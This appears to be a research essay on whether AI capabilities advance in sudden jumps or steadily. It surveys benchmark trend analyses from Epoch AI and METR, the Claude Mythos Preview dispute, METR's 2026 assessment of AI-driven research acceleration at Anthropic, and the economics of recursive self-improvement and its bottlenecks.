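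The pattern is less clear in real language. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some words dropped sharply at one size, but on most words it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp drop as one skill and a gradual improvement as several.

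The model is also incomplete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues. The paper's alternative "domino" model, in which a network learns skills in sequence, seems to match published results better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the original model to explain why a larger network gains less when text is scarce, because rereading the same text can't teach rare skills the text doesn't contain. More direct evidence of hidden steps comes from work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), which divided a language model's loss among groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average.

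### A claimed phase transition in a small model

A smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes, so researchers have to look for them with other measures, some of which can make gradual changes look abrupt. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They counted correct and incorrect words, measured word length and variety, and compared the statistics with those expected from random processes. Several of these measures changed at the same point in training, as the output went from fragments to recognisable words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They conclude that phase transitions are a general feature of language model training.

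The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The experiment covers one small model and one small collection of text. Hong and Hong argue that their measures avoid the problem of strict marking because they are continuous. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady progress on single letters can produce a steep rise in correct words. Longer words, a larger vocabulary and fewer errors would all follow from the same gradual improvement in spelling, so the agreement between these measures adds little evidence.

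The smooth loss curve doesn't refute the claim either, because under the quantization model most real transitions would be invisible there. To tell a reorganisation from a threshold effect, researchers would need to find the mechanism behind the spelling, check whether it formed abruptly, and then block it, as Chen and colleagues did for grammar. Small models can undergo abrupt changes, since Olsson and colleagues had already found one in transformers with only two layers.

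### When would one step show in general ability?

A single new skill would noticeably raise a network's general ability only if many other skills depended on it. Lubana and colleagues include this idea in their definition of emergence, which requires performance on several tasks to improve together because the network has learned a structure the tasks share. Grammar was the shared structure in their invented language, and induction heads may similarly support many skills in real language models.

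The size of the step also depends on what else the network has already learned. Suppose a capability index averages scores on 1,000 tasks, and 300 of them need one skill that the network lacks. Each of those 300 also needs four other skills. If the network has a 50 per cent chance of already having each of the four, learning the missing skill will immediately enable it to do only about 19 more tasks (300 × 0.5⁴), and the rest will follow gradually. If the chance is 90 per cent, it will gain about 197 tasks at once, and the index will rise by almost 20 points. A shared skill therefore has a much larger immediate effect if the network learns it after most of the others.

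In ordinary training, networks usually learn widely useful skills early. Induction heads and attention to grammatical links both formed near the beginning of training, when the models could do little else. For such a skill to arrive late, something must hold it back. The skill might depend on a long series of earlier skills, be rare in the training data despite its usefulness, or be impossible for a network of that design.

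The design of the one-layer transformers kept them from gaining a skill. No amount of ordinary training gave them induction heads, but they could form them once each attention head had one extra adjustable number. This small change had a broad effect, as a phase change requires, but it did not put those models ahead of others because any two-layer transformer could already do the same.

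## Have the strongest AI systems improved in jumps?

Reasoning may be a widely useful skill that language models gained late. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, when language models already knew a great deal and could write code. If training models to reason completed abilities that were nearly in place, the scores of the leading systems should have jumped around then.

### A test of eight curves

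In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures. Two already existed, the ECI and METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. It built the other two in much the same way as the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

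The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola,

*y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*),

which rises to infinity at the date *t*₀. A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so they judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the early models, compared its predictions for the next six months with the real scores, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

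On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The study can't separate the possible causes of the jump because developers made several changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and gave them more computing power for each answer. Some of these changes were large increases in what developers put in, so the jump may not have had the small cause that a phase change requires.

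On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted results best. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend. But the measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

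Several other upward-bending curves, including the hyperbola, predicted almost as well as the two lines. To see why, suppose an index gains 15 points in 18 months and another 30 in the next 18. With *t* in years, a line whose slope doubles halfway, a quadratic curve (5*t* + 3.33*t*²) and a hyperbola (45*t*/(6 − *t*)) all pass through those points.

| Years | Line whose slope doubles | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
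|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2.25 | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3.5 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| 5 | 85 | 108 | 225 |
| 6 | 105 | 150 | infinite |

During the three years of data, the curves are never more than about 3 points apart, a difference that ordinary scatter between models would hide. Six months after the data end, the slowest and fastest curves are still only 8 points apart. A hyperbola that fits well today is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress will approach infinity on some future date.

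A trend for "the leading systems" also depends on which company is in the lead. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate that year, and the rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, at a different time, nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later at Anthropic.

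### The trend in task length

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, it estimated that time horizons for models released since 2024 doubled every three to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts this growth at about tenfold a year.

This looked like a slope change while it was happening. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. He had thought models might jump to eight-hour tasks by then if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. Developers did scale it up, but GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter hours.

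The time horizon at 80 per cent success has followed a different trend from the one at 50 per cent. According to one reader of *METR Time Horizons*, it grew little after GPT-4, then rose rapidly because of reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier rate of growth after OpenAI's o3 model. That would be a jump spread over about a year. Some METR staff suspect that noise inflated the newest models' 50 per cent horizons, which would explain part of the difference.

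The same proportional increase in task length can also require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A slight gain in ability could move a model's time horizon quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, which would look like a jump.

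This doesn't explain away the recent acceleration. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the models that crossed the easy stretch came before reasoning models. If anything, correcting for the easy stretch would make the early progress look slower and the later speed-up larger.

The human workers' times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks where METR had few timings or none. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much more certain than any one model's horizon.

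In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis makes the broader objection that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each point means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If he is right, a jump on one index could be an ordinary step on an equally reasonable one. Comparing several measures helps, though they may all share a bias towards programming and mathematics.

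### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced, but did not publicly release, Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year, so a gain of eight points would normally have taken about six months. It took two, which puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the trend, far below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off for a substantial jump.

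Anthropic also estimated how much its rate of progress had increased, but the estimate depended heavily on where it placed the break. The rate rose 1.86-fold with a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with a break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because the new slope depended almost entirely on the score of Mythos Preview, and one high score isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if the higher rate lasted, by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. Its author thought this unlikely and expected Mythos Preview to prove an outlier.

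In May, METR put the time horizon of an early version of the model at 16 hours or more, with a wide margin of error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and on the existing trend the horizon would have grown to about 18 hours two months later. Two forecasts based on Anthropic's index were 40 and 87 hours. METR's estimate is compatible with all three figures, so the best-known measure of AI progress could not show whether the model was a jump.

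The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A fivefold increase is a large cause, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that pace. However, one outside guess is that training took around 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though Anthropic may still have been above its own trend.

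Anthropic may also have tuned the model more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones. When outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on the industry-wide trend. Todd took this as a conflict between two indices. A commenter replied that both charts use Anthropic's data, and that the conversion only allows a comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. On that reading the charts don't conflict, because Anthropic had been behind on the index and jumped to catch up, while the field as a whole did not jump.

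The most consequential explanation is that AI had already begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic denied this. It interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work, though it kept the details secret. Todd also considered whether the model had learned general skills for planning and correcting errors, in which case an AI that could handle tasks lasting weeks would soon handle tasks lasting months. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in several weeks can't necessarily run a project that takes years. Todd thought the most likely causes were chance, catching up and a large training run.

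### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and was back on the old trend. This was only weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Opus models are a smaller and cheaper class, and Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on this one before the company could use Mythos Preview to help.

Many more results were available by November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single step at Mythos Preview, with no other change, would fit the data from Anthropic's public models alone. When he includes models that Anthropic has used internally, progress since the break is about 1.9 times as fast as before. These data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence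 that METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

A lasting rise in the rate of improvement now fits the data, while a jump alone no longer does. The rise is much smaller than the 4.28-fold figure that alarmed people in April. It remains unclear whether there was also a jump at Mythos Preview, because a moderate jump with a moderate rise in the rate looks much like a larger rise in the rate alone.

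The newest model in the series may be another step. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which the AI has to speed up the training of a small language model.

A much sharper break has appeared in training loss, the measure that usually changes most smoothly. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The probability that the models typically gave to the correct next word or symbol grew by 2 per cent a year before the break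 and by 17 per cent a year after it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the prediction stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. Loss could then have fallen smoothly with compute, as it always had, while the chart against release dates bent sharply. OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would test this.

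Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also gives Anthropic's loss curve, explains that the two kinds of measure needn't agree because loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes later. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another possible reason, which METR presents only as a hypothesis. Loss measures how well a model predicts one word at a time, while the indices reward models that make good use of a long answer, and models differ in how well they do that.

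### Sudden results from steady ability

The results that attract the most attention have changed much faster than any index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

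Steady progress could produce such a rise. On the S-curve that Epoch AI uses, going from 1 to 70 per cent takes about 5.5/*a* points of capability, where *a* is the steepness of the benchmark. If *a* is 0.5, that is 11 points, or eight months at 16 points a year, a rate close to Anthropic's old one. If *a* is 0.1, it is 55 points, or more than three years at the same rate, and the rise would be strong evidence of a jump. One early score and one late one aren't enough to determine *a*. The score also depends on the software around the model, since the same model scored 70 per cent with one setup and 100 per cent with another.

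Mathematics has changed just as abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples, which might seem easiest for a machine, made up a smaller share of AI's solutions than of recent human ones, so a single technique is unlikely to explain the wave.

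Open problems are an extreme case of all-or-nothing marking. Human mathematicians have already solved the problems within their reach, so the remaining ones lie just beyond it or further. An AI can therefore go from solving none of them to solving many when it improves from slightly weaker than the best mathematicians to slightly stronger. Suppose the 100 problems are spread evenly over 25 points of capability above the best human level. An AI that gains 16 points a year would solve none until it reached that level, then 32 in the next six months. Developers also spent far more effort on famous problems in 2026 than before. The number of solved problems is evidence of a very large change in what AI can achieve, but a threshold effect and more effort could account for it without a jump in ability.

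METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, with data up to August 2026, compares several fields. Discoveries of security flaws in software had accelerated most.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
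| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

According to the reports, AI found about two fifths of the flaws in cURL and nearly half of those in OpenSSL, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. Most of the flaws that AI found in cURL were minor. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation often comes months or years after discovery.

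METR found weaker signs of acceleration in mathematics. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and the number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July. METR found no clear change in optimisation. For example, the chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and AI's five contributions to a public contest to train a small language model faster had little effect on the overall pace of improvement.

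Differences in scoring might explain some of this pattern. A security flaw is either found or missed, and a theorem is either proved or not, so steady progress can suddenly start to produce results. A speed record improves with every small gain, and the pace of those improvements had not increased. METR suggests other explanations, such as heavy spending on the search for flaws. AI companies may also keep their best optimisations secret, in which case the public record would not show a speed-up even if there had been one.

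The verdict on mathematics is now out of date. METR's survey listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, but in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In optimisation, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm for linear programming that researchers had sought for decades (Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). But this too was a yes-or-no question, about whether such an algorithm exists, and the answer does not by itself make any program in METR's survey run faster.

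### Benchmarks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's progress on benchmarks greatly overstates what it can do at work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For the same models, extrapolating from the ECI gives a task length at 80 per cent success that is 33 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. For the leading systems of 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

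Critics replied that the ECI may be the wrong basis for such a comparison, and suggested that Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two companies. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and METR trusts its own measurements only up to 16 hours.

They also object that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly shorten the measured horizon at 80 per cent success. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent and 1 hour at 80 per cent, so tasks have to be 14 times shorter for the odds of success to rise from even to four to one. If 15 per cent of the tasks were impossible, the model would need to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Those odds, sixteen to one, would require tasks another 14 times shorter, or about four minutes long. If 20 per cent were impossible, the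 model could not reach 80 per cent at any task length.

A fixed share of impossible tasks could thus explain most of a 33-fold gap, but not its growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but critics have answered this part of his case least well.

METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the people it timed were new to the job, as a contractor would be. Its researchers had found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's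 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI had designed for them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. Low scores like these are compatible with sudden change, because much real work is worth little until it is reliable.

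## Could AI that improves AI cross a threshold?

AI now does much of the work of building AI, so each improvement could help produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The process sustains itself only if better AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

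### The critical value

Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. Software doubles in quality when it needs half the computing power to reach the same level of ability.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that effort grows in step with quality, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research. After one doubling, improvements are harder to find, and keeping up the old pace takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort. The AI can supply only twice as much. The next doubling therefore takes

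2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. Each doubling is quicker than the one before if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years | over 10,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 15 years |
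| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

In the last row, doublings 11 to 30 take less than three weeks in total. No real company could work that fast, so the formula must fail at some point. It describes the direction of the process but can't be used to predict where it ends.

The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, but they would duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers at a given moment raises the rate of discovery by only 41 per cent, then at *r* = 2 each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. The critical value of *r* is still 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it.

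### How strong is the feedback now?

Over a period of steady progress, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which makes *r* about 1, the critical value.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues collect published figures for yearly gains in software efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for everything developers do to improve a model. If research effort tripled each year, those figures correspond to values of *r* from about 0.4 to 2.1. The figures measure somewhat different things, but even together they can't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

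People still do part of the research, so the strength of the feedback also depends on how much research effort rises when software improves. It equals *r* multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort when software gets 1 per cent better. If *r* is 1 and that rise is half a per cent, the strength is 0.5, and the process can't sustain itself.

Feedback below the critical value still speeds up progress. The equations of Cunningham and colleagues imply that feedback of strength *k* eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by at least 1/(1 − *k*), if the workforce and computing power keep growing as before. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, and a strength of 0.9 is enough to multiply it by ten. The pace rises without limit only if the strength reaches 1. So a company whose pace of progress has doubled has not necessarily crossed the threshold.

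Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present feedback strength using Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. Doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, research effort would have to double over the same 4.5 points, or rise by roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which gives a feedback strength of a little under 0.6.

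Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years could therefore understate today's feedback.

### Computing limits and human bottlenecks

The feedback can also weaken as it runs, because research needs more than AI labour. It also needs computing power to test ideas. Experiments use most of a developer's research computing power, and final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

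If experiments and labour contribute equally to research effort, and doubling both doubles it, then doubling labour alone raises it by only 41 per cent. In that case, if computing power stays fixed, the critical value of *r* rises from 1 to 2, near the top of the published range. If AI labour can't replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers soon stop helping. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments, based on changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

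People could also hold up the process. If they have to do 10 per cent of the work and can't do it any faster, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI may lack research taste, which is judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

AI may also improve only some parts of a system. For example, suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a hundred times as efficient would still make training slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

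Some of the best past ideas, including the transformer, also brought larger savings in larger training runs. If that is generally true of good ideas, an AI could think of many improvements that help little until its developer has much larger computers. But developers may have found such ideas because they expected their computers to grow. If so, an AI with fixed computing power might find ideas that work better with the computers it has.

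In practice, computing power would also grow, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. This second loop is slower, since factories and power stations take years to build, but it could keep progress going when the software loop alone would fade.

In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers concluded that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and said they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

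### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate the feedback from surveys and public benchmarks. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

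METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

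With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic was not real.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times its old level and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times.

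Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's report, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging whether the feedback can sustain itself.

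Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly the result of AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

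### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

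Second, if experiments matter as much as labour, and the supply of computing power for them has not sped up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Software progress that is two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra roughly estimates today's gain in labour at ten times. She compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

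Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which agrees well with this. Kwa (2026), of METR, made an earlier calculation from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, though some of his colleagues disagree.

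Cotra's answer depends heavily on its inputs. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, and software and compute contributing equally, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour has to rise only about 3.2-fold. If labour counts for two thirds of research effort rather than half, with experiments making up the rest, a threefold gain in software progress requires about five times the labour instead of nine.

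A tenfold gain may still leave the feedback below its critical value, because the feedback's strength depends on how much the next improvement adds rather than on how much past improvements have added. dprkay puts the current trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If AI multiplied researchers' output by ten over one year, each point raised labour by about 8 per cent, and total research effort by about 4 per cent if experiments matter as much as labour. If the gain came within six months, each point raised total research effort by about 8 per cent. Both figures for total effort are below the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for *r* = 1, but 8 per cent would be about enough at *r* = 2. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index differs somewhat from Epoch AI's.

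Tom Davidson, who has long studied this feedback, reaches a similar view by dividing the loop into three stages. Higher ability brings more AI labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort brings higher ability. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He argues that the strongest claims about bottlenecks in the second stage are wrong, because AI labour could not have doubled the pace of research if computing power were already too scarce. But a shortage could still start to slow research later. His estimate of the third stage hardly changed.

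Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a good deal. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.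 The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They used several methods, which give different dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
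| Extend the trend in how much research output each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

Most of the dates are within a year and a half of each other, but the methods are far from independent. All of them use data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would shift several dates together. The first method also relies on a model that had just failed badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. When the group also required its runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because runs that had to meet only the November condition typically grew faster than from 1.2 to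 1.7 in six months.

Others who take the assessment seriously stop short of this forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. One reason he gives, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), is AI's rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers.

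The most striking change is Paul Christiano's, since he was the leading defender of gradual progress in the 2018 debates. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, though he gave his views as a private citizen. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk that AI would take over or disempower humanity within that year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. His main short-term worry is the feedback from AI improving AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that automation could rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of labour going into AI research. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and methods secure.

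Superintelligence in 2027 would probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's 2018 definition, because the world economy has not come close to doubling in four years. But he gives it a one-in-three chance, so he still thinks superintelligence will probably take longer.

### The case against a runaway process

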